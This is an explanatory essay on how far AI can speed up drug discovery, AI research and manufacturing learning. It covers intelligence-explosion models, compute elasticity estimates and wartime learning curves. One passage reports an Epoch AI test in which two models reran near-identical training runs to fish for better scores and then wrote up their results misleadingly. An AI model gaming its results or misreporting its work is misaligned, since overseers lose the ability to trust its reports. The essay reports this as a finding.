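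Specialised programs can do as well or better. BindCraft, described in Nature in 2025, succeeded with 10% to 100% of its designs, depending on the target. But even an 11% success rate is high enough to reduce the number of designs a laboratory needs to test. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, 26 designs give a 95% chance of at least one success. With a 1% chance, it would take about 300. This mostly saves money and materials rather than time, since a laboratory can test 300 designs side by side in about the time it takes to test 26. A protein that attaches to its target may also attach to other things, break down in the blood or do nothing for the disease, and each possibility takes further experiments to rule out.

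AI can generate hypotheses as well as molecules. Nature published papers on two such systems in 2026: Google's Co-Scientist, in which AI agents propose and criticise ideas, and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse.

Co-Scientist's best-known success concerns pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out that the DNA does this by using tails from different viruses, but they had not yet published the answer. Co-Scientist ranked that explanation first after two days. Penadés said that having the idea at the start would have saved years. He also said that the pieces of the answer were already in print, and many of them came from his own group's experiments. The group could recognise the right answer only because it had already done the work to prove it.

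Robin's developers used it to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and suggested helping certain cells in the retina to clear away debris. It proposed drugs to test, analysed the results and chose the next experiments, while people did the laboratory work. In the second round it picked out ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months from first idea to finished paper. Finding out whether ripasudil helps patients would take much longer. The main trials of pegcetacoplan, the first drug that US regulators approved for the advanced form of the disease, followed patients for two years.

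AlphaFold shows what AI can do when the experiments have already been done. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by the time of training. The archive's managers estimate that a typical structure costs around $100,000, which puts the cost of the training data at about $17 billion. Few parts of biology have a comparable archive. There is none, for example, of how 170,000 different drugs affect people over ten years. Scientists still need experiments even with AlphaFold's predictions. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Those scientists may have been more productive anyway, but a predicted shape does make it easier to interpret the X-ray data from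 a real protein.

### Robots and trials

Automated laboratories could make experiments cheaper. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI describes connecting its model to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making protein without living cells. The model chose the mixtures, robots prepared and measured more than 36,000 of them, and people kept the machines supplied. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the previous record.

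Few human teams would have tried 36,000 mixtures. But the robots worked in only six rounds, because the model needed the results of one round to plan the next. The test was also unusually convenient because the protein glows, so a machine can read the result within hours. OpenAI tried the method on only one protein. An automated laboratory can do the same for any experiment that is small, quick and easy to measure, which excludes most experiments on animals and all experiments on patients.

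The best evidence on how much time AI saves over a whole project comes from the drug industry. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, reported in 2025 that it took an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for safety testing in animals. It puts the usual time at two and a half to four years. Its figures are self-reported and cover 22 projects. Even a saving of two years is modest, since developing a drug commonly takes more than ten.

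Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, is meant to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company used AI to choose the protein to attack and to help design the molecule, and had its candidate in about 18 months. Xu and colleagues published the first evidence that the drug might help patients in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), nearly six years after the project began. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a larger and longer one is needed to find out whether the benefit is real. Even if the design had taken no time at all, these results would have come out only about 18 months sooner.

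Fewer failures would help more than faster design, since only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted trial results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, compared with the usual rate of roughly half. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

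The numbers are small and the software is now old, but the pattern makes sense. Chemists have plenty of data on what makes a molecule poisonous. They have much less on whether blocking a particular protein will cure a disease, and AI can't learn from data nobody has collected. Jayatunga and colleagues estimate that if these rates held, and the last phase went no better than usual, about twice as many drugs would get from first trial to success. That would be a large gain for medicine, but far short of tenfold.

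OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the problems in its October run, which is close to the success rate of drugs in human trials. Each failure in mathematics cost at most about $1,000 and took at most a few hours, and other attempts could proceed in the meantime. A drug that fails in its second phase can cost tens of millions of dollars and take several years. If AI doubled the success rate in both fields, drug companies would save billions on failures, far more than mathematicians would.

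## Computing power for experiments in AI research

AI research lies between mathematics and drug development. Researchers have to test a new training method by training a model with it, but the whole experiment is a computation. It needs chips, electricity and running time, but no cell cultures or patients and hardly any manual work. An AI system can write the code, start the run, monitor it and analyse the results.

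Chips are the main physical input, and AI companies can't quickly get many more of them, because a new chip factory usually takes more than a year to build. Trammell also points out that extra chips don't shorten every training run.

AI systems that do research run on the same kind of chips as AI experiments, so an AI company that runs twice as many of these systems may have to run fewer experiments. A drug company, by contrast, can use AI to think of new molecules without giving up any laboratory space.

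### Could software improve itself on a fixed stock of chips?

Some forecasters believe that AI could improve very rapidly without any additional chips. Once AI systems can do AI research, they would find more efficient algorithms. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, who would find further improvements, and so on. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of computing bottlenecks, calls this a software intelligence explosion. He defines it as effective computing power for training growing at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. If algorithms normally become about three times as efficient each year, that is more than ten years of progress in one year.

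The idea production function shows when this could happen. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If research needed only thinking, then

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers speed it up more than the harder problems slow it down.

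*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, adds experiments to the equation. The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing:

- If the elasticity is above 1, thinking can make up for missing experiments, and an explosion still requires only that λ exceed β.
- If it is exactly 1, (1 − c) × λ has to exceed β, where c is the weight of computing in research.
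- If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress may speed up for a while, but it slows again as ideas get harder to find.

If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

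For the economy as a whole, λ is about a third of β. Software seems much easier to improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the corresponding ratio for AI software at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations. Most of the uncertainty that better data could remove is about how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains leads to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

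Those simulations leave out the computing that experiments need. Computing takes very roughly two thirds of research spending at the leading AI companies. With that share and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between computing and research labour, an explosion would require λ to be more than three times β, a ratio above the whole 95% range. The need for computing could therefore prevent an explosion even without imposing a ceiling. If the elasticity is well above 1, this need hardly matters.

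### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the companies' own purchases. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that could easily use computing in place of people should have responded by buying far more of it per employee. A company that needed the two in fixed proportions should hardly have changed the mix. In symbols,

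ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant,

where K is the amount of computing used for research, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of computing and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computing. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company ends up with about three times as much computing per employee. With an elasticity of 2.58, it ends up with about 380 times as much.

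The data run to 2024 and cover OpenAI from 2016, Google DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. They provide 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, so thinking and computing are good substitutes and there is no ceiling.

The baseline model treats all computing as equally useful, however large the companies' AI models become. But a technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the company's best model. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the input is the number of such experiments a company can run. In this version, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean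 that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

Both estimates come from the same pattern of spending, in which the companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to computing. If they were buying computations, whose price was falling, they seem to have been choosing computing over people. But if they were buying experiments near the size of the largest training runs, they spent more because they needed those experiments, and the runs grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages.

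Measurement error alone can't explain the gap between the two estimates. Allowing for it, the baseline estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3.9, while the estimate adjusted for the size of training runs reaches at most about 0.7. The answer depends on which model is right, and Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The baseline model has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and the adjustment changed it completely.

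The data are weak in several places. The staff numbers include people in sales and operations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The worst problem is that the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report, which put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at a third of its spending on training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

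The assumption that research computing is always a third of training computing weakens the lower estimate most. It means that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input whose importance the model is supposed to measure. The same figures also appear on both sides of the equation. Once the model adjusts for training computing, wages and chip prices can explain only the number of staff. The fact that this version accounts for 98% of the variation is therefore no reason to trust it.

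### Why chips might matter less than factory machines

Epoch AI had no good measurement of the elasticity for AI research, so it used the manufacturing figure of 0.7 and concluded that an explosion would stall before software became even ten times as efficient. With that elasticity and equal weights, progress can reach at most about five times today's pace, which is too slow to fit ten years of progress into one.

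Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts even a ceiling of 30. He argues that even with no new chips, an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could find much better algorithms, make every part of the system more efficient, design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has much less to gain from extra thought.

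The manufacturing estimates also leave out gains in ability, which could be large. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would advance if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. These are only guesses, but adding researchers is different from making them more able. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

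Davidson argues that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that their number doesn't rise. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments determined how fast algorithms improve, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

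This is good evidence that large experiments weren't the main limit during those years, but weaker evidence about a future with millions of AI researchers, because having fewer experiments does little harm when researchers are the scarcer input. Whitfill and Wu can't test the argument with their data either, because they assume that the number of large experiments stayed the same.

Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes rapid progress in one set of small experiments, a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 77 successive records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, about a 32-fold improvement. But the contest doesn't show how many of the techniques behind these records would help a model thousands of times larger.

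A commenter on Davidson's analysis gives another argument against the ceiling. The commenter imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. An economist there could apply the same formula and conclude that even billions of geniuses would speed up AI progress only about fourfold. Yet real AI companies, with far fewer researchers than that, make progress much more than four times as fast as one slow researcher would. The formula gives the wrong answer because its equal weights assume that thinking and computing are about equally scarce at the start. The commenter thinks it would be an astonishing coincidence if that were true today, since computing has grown so much faster than the workforce.

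This shows that the numerical ceilings are unreliable, but not that they are too low. The true ceiling is below five if chips are already scarcer than researchers, and above five if researchers are scarcer.

Davidson settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, and gives a software explosion, as he defines it, a 10% to 40% chance. He says the choice of elasticity within that range makes little difference until thinking has grown about a hundred-thousand-fold, but it matters well before then. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in thinking gives a 32-fold speed-up at an elasticity of 1 but only a tenfold one at 0.83.

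Better evidence would have to come from an experiment on research itself. A company could randomly assign different computing budgets to similar research teams and measure how much each team improved its algorithms. It could also hold the number of chips fixed and vary the number of AI researchers. With equal weights, ten times as much thinking would make research about 4.6 times as productive under Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate, 2.4 times as productive under the manufacturing estimate, and no more productive if the elasticity is zero. Differences this large should be easy to detect. But only a few companies could afford to test whether the improvements work in the largest models, because each test would need a huge training run. None of them appears to have published such a trial.

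### What happened in 2026

The leading companies have meanwhile added a great deal of AI labour to their research, but they did not add it at random, and their stock of chips changed over the same period. The most detailed outside study of the results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

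Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing isn't the cause, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

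The speed-up is highly uncertain, ranging from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because the company may tune its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals do.

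Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions. Outsiders therefore can't check the part that bears most directly on whether chips limit AI research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the supply of research labour by much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on the computing used to train it and the efficiency of the software. If the computing grows at its usual rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these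 have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, software progress speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour, so research labour must have increased four- to nine-fold. The figure may now be nearer ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

Cotra assumes an elasticity of 1, but a lower elasticity would considerably change the required increase in labour. At 0.7, labour would have to increase 5-fold to 26-fold. At 0.5, more labour could at most double the speed of software progress, so no increase could triple it. A confirmed threefold speed-up would be evidence against the lowest estimates of the elasticity, unless Anthropic had also given its researchers many more chips for experiments. It could do so even while computing power for training grew at its usual rate.

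On METR's evidence, the amount of thinking was one of the limits on AI research, because progress sped up when AI supplied more of it. Computing power was probably another, since a tenfold gain in labour would otherwise have sped up software progress by far more than two or three times. Neither conclusion shows what would happen if the stock of chips were fixed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, working without help, the company's AI agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

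Agents are thus already good at looking after experiments, which fits the idea that AI research needs few people to run them. The agents failed tasks because they lacked the skill to do them, so more chips for experiments wouldn't have helped. A success rate of 46% also doesn't mean that researchers have 46% less to do, because somebody has to find out which attempts failed. The agents also use expensive computing that could have gone to experiments. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

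*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could carry out a whole research project. Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their work with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

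Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models spent some of their chip time repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both then wrote up their results misleadingly.

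Computing power was not the main limit here, since the models wasted some of it. They lacked good ideas and the judgement to give up on bad ones. But a lack of ideas wasn't the whole problem, because two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to remember the published method from their training and still couldn't match its results. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better at it than models from a year ago would have.

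The results from Anthropic and Epoch AI are compatible because the models in Epoch AI's test had to do everything themselves, while Anthropic's researchers can supply the judgement that the AI lacks. The researchers choose which questions to pursue and notice when a result looks too good to be true, and AI speeds up much of the rest.

AI needs less judgement when each experiment uses little computing power. In another case from *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an agent spent two days trying about 700 changes to the code that trains a small model. It kept about 20 of them, which together cut the training time by about 11%. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said he hadn't found these changes when he worked on the code by hand. The agent could be wrong 97% of the time because each trial took only minutes. If each trial had needed the 3,000 chip-hours that Epoch AI allowed for a whole project,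 the search would have taken 2.1 million chip-hours. When experiments are that large, an AI researcher with poor judgement uses up its computing power much sooner than one that can tell in advance which experiments are worth running.

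## Learning by doing

People find things out while making goods to sell, as Pfizer's engineers did with the Covid vaccine. Economists use the term "learning by doing" for improvement that comes from producing or using a thing rather than from separate research. If learning by doing accounts for much of technological progress, a huge supply of machine researchers would speed up only part of that progress, because somebody would still have to make the goods to get the experience.

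Other causes of falling costs are easy to mistake for learning by doing. Suppose the pizzeria needs less labour per pizza this year than last. The owner may have bought a dough mixer, which is new equipment, or a food laboratory may have developed a dough that rises faster, which is research. The pizzeria may now have enough orders for one cook to spend the whole evening on toppings, which is an economy of scale and disappears when orders fall. Or the cooks may have worked out where to keep the cheese so that nobody has to cross the kitchen for it, which is learning by doing. That saving should last even if orders fall, at least until the people who know about it leave.

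### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of how the cost of an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. His result, now known as Wright's law, is

cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−b),

where b shows how steeply costs fall. Each time N doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage, which economists call the learning rate:

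learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, which corresponds to a b of 0.32. At that rate, if the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000 and the fourth 64,000. The 1,024th, ten doublings after the first, takes 100,000 × 0.8^10, or about 10,700 hours, which is 11% of the first aeroplane's total.

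A factory that builds 100 aeroplanes a month completes those ten doublings in about ten months, but at that rate the next ten would take more than 800 years. Learning can therefore keep costs falling quickly only if the rate of production keeps rising or the factory moves on to something new.

Wright's law fits many other products, including ships, machine tools and semiconductors. But Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call it a learning curve. Wright attributed the falling cost partly to workers becoming more proficient, but also to fewer interruptions from design changes, machine set-up time being spread over more aeroplanes, and better tools that let factories hire less skilled people. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, notes that these reasons closely match the ones Adam Smith gave in 1776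 for the high output of a pin factory. Smith was explaining the advantages of dividing up work on a large scale, which a factory could have without a long history of production.

### From the factory to the whole economy

Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on this idea in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). In the growth models of the time, technology simply improved over the years. Arrow called such trend projections "a confession of ignorance" and proposed that experience caused the improvement. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by almost 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

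Arrow measured experience by cumulative investment, meaning all the machines that firms have ever installed, because each new machine gives people new problems to solve. A firm buys a machine because it expects a profit, but people also learn from building and running it, so the next machine is better. Productivity therefore rises as a by-product of investment. Other firms can buy the better machine too, and nobody pays the first firm for what people learned from its investment, so firms invest less than would be best for everybody.

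Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, gives a simplified version in which productivity depends on cumulative output, as in Wright's law. In the long run,

growth of productivity = b × growth of the labour force ÷ (1 − b).

With a b of 0.32 and a labour force growing by 1% a year, productivity grows by about 0.5% a year. Steady growth requires a growing number of people, as it does in Charles Jones's model, except that the people in his model do research instead of producing things. We therefore can't tell from long-run trends in population and productivity which model is right.

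But Young thinks experience can't be enough. People have always produced things, so if practice alone could raise productivity without limit, technology should have advanced fairly steadily throughout history, but it often stood still. For thousands of years Europeans used a harness that half strangled their horses, and ploughmen worked with it every day without finding a better one. The Avars brought one when they invaded from the east in the sixth century.

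Young therefore assumes that each product offers only a limited amount to learn. People explore an invention's possibilities by producing it, and improvement then stops until somebody invents something else. Jovanovic and Nyarko, in *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*, make the same assumption and add that people lose some of their skill when they switch to a new technology, which can discourage them from switching. Even so, the gains before learning runs out amount to several hundred percent in some activities, according to *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*.

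Inventions also need improvement before they are very useful. After James Watt improved the steam engine in 1765, its makers still stuffed rags into the gaps between piston and cylinder, and its main use was pumping water out of mines. As late as 1869, waterwheels and turbines supplied nearly half of the power in American manufacturing. Young uses this history to show that inventors and producers depend equally on each other. But some of the important improvements were themselves inventions, such as the boring mill that made cylinders accurate enough to do without the rags.

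In Young's model, growth is limited by whichever is scarcer, invention or learning from production. If invention is expensive or markets are small, nobody invents, and the speed of learning makes no difference. If invention is cheap and markets are large, inventors get ahead of what producers can make well. Growth then depends on how fast people learn from production, and a research subsidy does not raise it in the long run.

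Cheap machine researchers would push an economy towards that second situation. However, Young takes the amount each worker learns as fixed, and he counts deliberate efforts to learn from production as research. AI might learn much more from each unit a factory makes, in which case the limit would be looser than the model implies.

### The false learning curve

Suppose that the cost of a product falls by 10% a year however much of it firms make, perhaps because its materials are getting cheaper, and that cumulative output doubles every two years. After two years the cost is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of what it was. Output has doubled once, so a graph of cost against cumulative output shows a learning rate of 19%. The data fit Wright's law very well, although nobody has learned anything from production. A government that paid firms to double their output sooner would get more of the product, but the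 cost would still fall by only 10% a year.

Suppose instead that the true learning rate is 10% and costs also fall by 5% a year for outside reasons. After two years the cost is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, which is again about 81%. The graph is the same, but this time the subsidy would lower costs a little.

Causation can also run backwards, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out a model by the economist William Nordhaus that includes this effect. If output grows steadily,

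apparent b = (a + b × d) ÷ (a × ε + d).

- a is the rate at which costs fall for outside reasons.
- b is the true effect of experience.
- d is the rate at which demand would grow if the price stayed the same.
- ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

The apparent effect equals the true one if a is zero. But if b is zero and a is not, the formula still gives a positive number, so there appears to be a learning curve even though no learning has occurred.

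Including the passage of time in the statistics as a separate cause rarely solves the problem, because when output grows by a steady percentage, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in a nearly straight line with time. The two explanations then fit the data about equally well. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which production rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost. The Second World War provided hundreds of such cases, because American forces ordered what they needed for the fighting and changed their orders as the war went on.

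### Ships and bombers

The best-known wartime example is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers to one basic design. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping found that the yards' productivity followed their cumulative output more closely than the passage of time, and his study became standard evidence for learning by doing. In 2001 Thompson returned to the records, collected better data on the yards' equipment, and found that Rapping had greatly overestimated the effect of learning. Much of the gain came from new equipment, and some of the rest came from lower-quality work.

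Other researchers used the same ships to measure forgetting, and their estimates implied that a year later a yard would retain only 3.2% of what it had learned. Mishina asks who could have had this knowledge in the first place, and how they could forget it so fast. A figure that extreme may mean that an effect statistically attributed to experience had another cause.

Mishina instead studied a single factory, the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber. The first five aircraft of the mass-produced version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure had fallen 89%, to 15,316. Fitting Wright's law to the monthly figures gives a learning rate of about 28%.

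The usual alternative explanations don't account for most of this. Boeing finished nearly all its investment in 1942, and equipment it had planned for 75 aircraft a month eventually produced 362 a month. The air force kept adding guns, so the bomber didn't get simpler. The workers didn't have years of practice either. Many skilled men enlisted or became supervisors, and the number of women at the plant, most of them new to factory work, rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944.

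Mishina concludes that managers did most of the learning, by finding ways to move work through the plant faster. The average aircraft spent about a month and a half in the building in late 1942, but only half a month in 1944. Parts fitted better, so workers spent less time correcting them, and the right parts more often arrived when needed. These changes saved hours without requiring anyone to work faster, because workers had been spending so much time waiting, fetching parts and redoing work.

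Hours per aircraft then rose by 39% between August and December 1944, as Boeing cut production. Cumulative output was still growing, so under Wright's law the hours should have kept falling. Mishina found that the plant's highest monthly output to date predicted the hours better than cumulative output did. In his view, managers learn when they have to exceed their previous record, and merely repeating the work teaches them little. He estimates that this kind of learning would have reduced hours by about 78% by itself, and that the ordinary advantages of a high rate of production would have reduced them by 65%. (The two effects multiply, so they don't add up to more than 100%.)

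This explanation depends heavily on a few months after the peak, because output and record output rose together until then. Boeing was also converting the plant to build a different bomber during those months, which could have raised the hours on its own. In a comment on Mishina's study, the economist Ross Thomson writes that new machines and methods probably explain much of the early improvement. Productivity rose 14% a month until mid-1942 and 4% a month afterwards, so learning is a better explanation for the later, slower growth.

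Lafond and colleagues found that costs often kept falling when production was cut. The labour needed for one of Ford's armoured cars, for example, continued to decline after monthly output had dropped far below its peak. They put together three much larger sets of wartime data and estimated the effects of experience and outside progress at the same time:

| Data | Learning rate | Share of the decline due to outside progress |
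|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Army contract prices, by branch | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. Most of the labour data come from the aircraft industry, which suggests that Wright's 20% was never typical of manufacturing as a whole. At a 20% learning rate, a firm would have to multiply its cumulative output nearly 50-fold to cut its costs by a factor of 3.5, which corresponds to a century of normal TFP growth. At 4%, the same cut would require a several billion-fold increase in output. If rates like these are normal, experience with existing products can't have been the main source of long-run progress.

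Even the estimated effect of experience may include the effects of anything else that grew along with a product's output, such as research to improve it or, in the labour data, extra machines. The contract prices are also weak evidence, because the estimated effect of experience disappears when each branch is allowed its own rate of outside progress.

### Learning under pressure

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) shows that wartime aircraft plants with more accumulated experience had already been more productive over the previous twelve months. Officials probably sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver, so some of the traditional learning curve reflects their choice of plants rather than learning by doing.

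Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using changes in military strategy. When the air force wanted more bombers, demand rose at every plant that made bombers, whether or not it was efficient. For each of roughly 200 production lines, he predicted changes in demand from the output of the same type of aircraft at all other plants. An extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year.

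The effect was strongest in plants already using their buildings and machines intensively. Output per hour rose 60% more at these plants than at others, and TFP rose twice as much. A plant with spare capacity could meet a big order by adding a shift, but a full one had to find a better way of working. Plants replaced hand-fitting with assembly lines, passed work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism.

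Car makers had used assembly lines for decades before aircraft makers adopted them during the war. Aircraft executives had thought planes were too complicated to build that way, and peacetime orders were too small to justify trying. Part of the wartime gains in aircraft production therefore came from adopting a known method once large orders made it profitable. More thinking would have added little to that part, and so would more experience without large orders.

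Ilzetzki doesn't claim to have separated learning from economies of scale, because current and cumulative output moved too closely together. When he controls for current output, the effect of experience fades quickly. Chodorow-Reich (2021), commenting on an earlier version, points out that such tight labour markets are rare, which makes the result hard to check in peacetime.

### A car plant and an airliner

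In a 2013 study, the economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson followed an American car plant through a production year. Defects per car fell steeply in the first weeks after the plant started making new models. When a second shift began later, its workers made about as few mistakes from the outset as the first shift was making by then. If the knowledge had stayed mainly with the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started badly. Levitt and his co-authors conclude that most of the knowledge had become part of the plant's equipment and procedures.

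This fits the evidence from Boeing, where new workers also did well, but some factories lose what they have learned. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied a maker of commercial aircraft whose costs didn't fall steadily with cumulative production. A model in which experience fades over time fits the data much better. Ilzetzki gives Benkard's estimate of the loss as 5% a month. At that rate, a firm that stopped production would have about 54% of its experience left after a year. Only part of the experience with one generation of aircraft carried over to the next, as Jovanovic and Nyarko's model would predict.

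Car plants make many cars every day, so workers can fix a fault and see the result within hours. Airliners are built much more slowly, which gives workers more time to leave or forget what they learned between one plane and the next. The evidence on forgetting therefore gives some reason to think that careful records would help more in industries with low output, though no records contain everything a skilled fitter knows.

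### How much of it is thinking?

Some learning by doing is simply practice. Psychologists have found that people get faster at rolling cigars and reading upside-down text the more they do it, and that their improvement follows a curve much like Wright's. But evidence from the second shift at the car plant and the newcomers at Boeing suggests that individual practice explains only a small part of the improvement in a complicated factory.

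Mishina tested whether thinking could explain the rest. He used the number of months since production began as a measure of how much time people had for thinking, but it couldn't explain why hours rose again at the end. The savings also had little relation to the hours that design engineers and toolmakers logged.

This doesn't show that thinking was unimportant, because neither measure includes the managers. The staff who planned and controlled production grew from 200 in 1939 to almost 3,000 by January 1945, although some of them were working on the newer bomber by then. The purchasing department's staff for tracking outside parts grew from 6 to 130. These staff kept track of parts, checked on suppliers and worked out what was holding up the next aircraft. Most of that is cognitive labour, spent on problems that kept arising in production.

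Research can depend on production in the same way. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of the chemical industry in which costs were most closely related to cumulative output for products that had their own research projects to improve the process. Firms probably spend more on such projects for products they make in large quantities, because a saving on each unit is then worth more in total. On a graph of cost against cumulative output, the whole improvement would appear to come from experience, although researchers had worked out how to achieve it.

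Nobody has measured what share of learning by doing is thinking, but it is probably large, and AI could do more of that thinking. A factory might record every delay and every badly fitting part, and have AI look for the cause of each one. Suppose this raised the learning rate from 20% to 30% per doubling of cumulative output. Costs would then fall to 11% of their original level after about 76 units instead of 1,024. The 30% figure is only an illustration, but if better analysis did raise the learning rate, the factory could reach the same cost with less production, though it would still need some.

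### Finding the problems beforehand

A more ambitious reply is that AI could find the problems before production starts, by simulating the factory or analysing its design more closely. This seems right for some of the problems at Boeing. The number of unfinished aircraft in a plant equals the number it completes each month multiplied by the months each one spends inside. Boeing completed 362 bombers a month, so if each had spent a month and a half inside, the building would have held more than 530 unfinished bombers. Each actually spent half a month there, and the building held about 175. Anybody with a floor plan could have worked out in 1941 that such high output would require aircraft to move through much faster.

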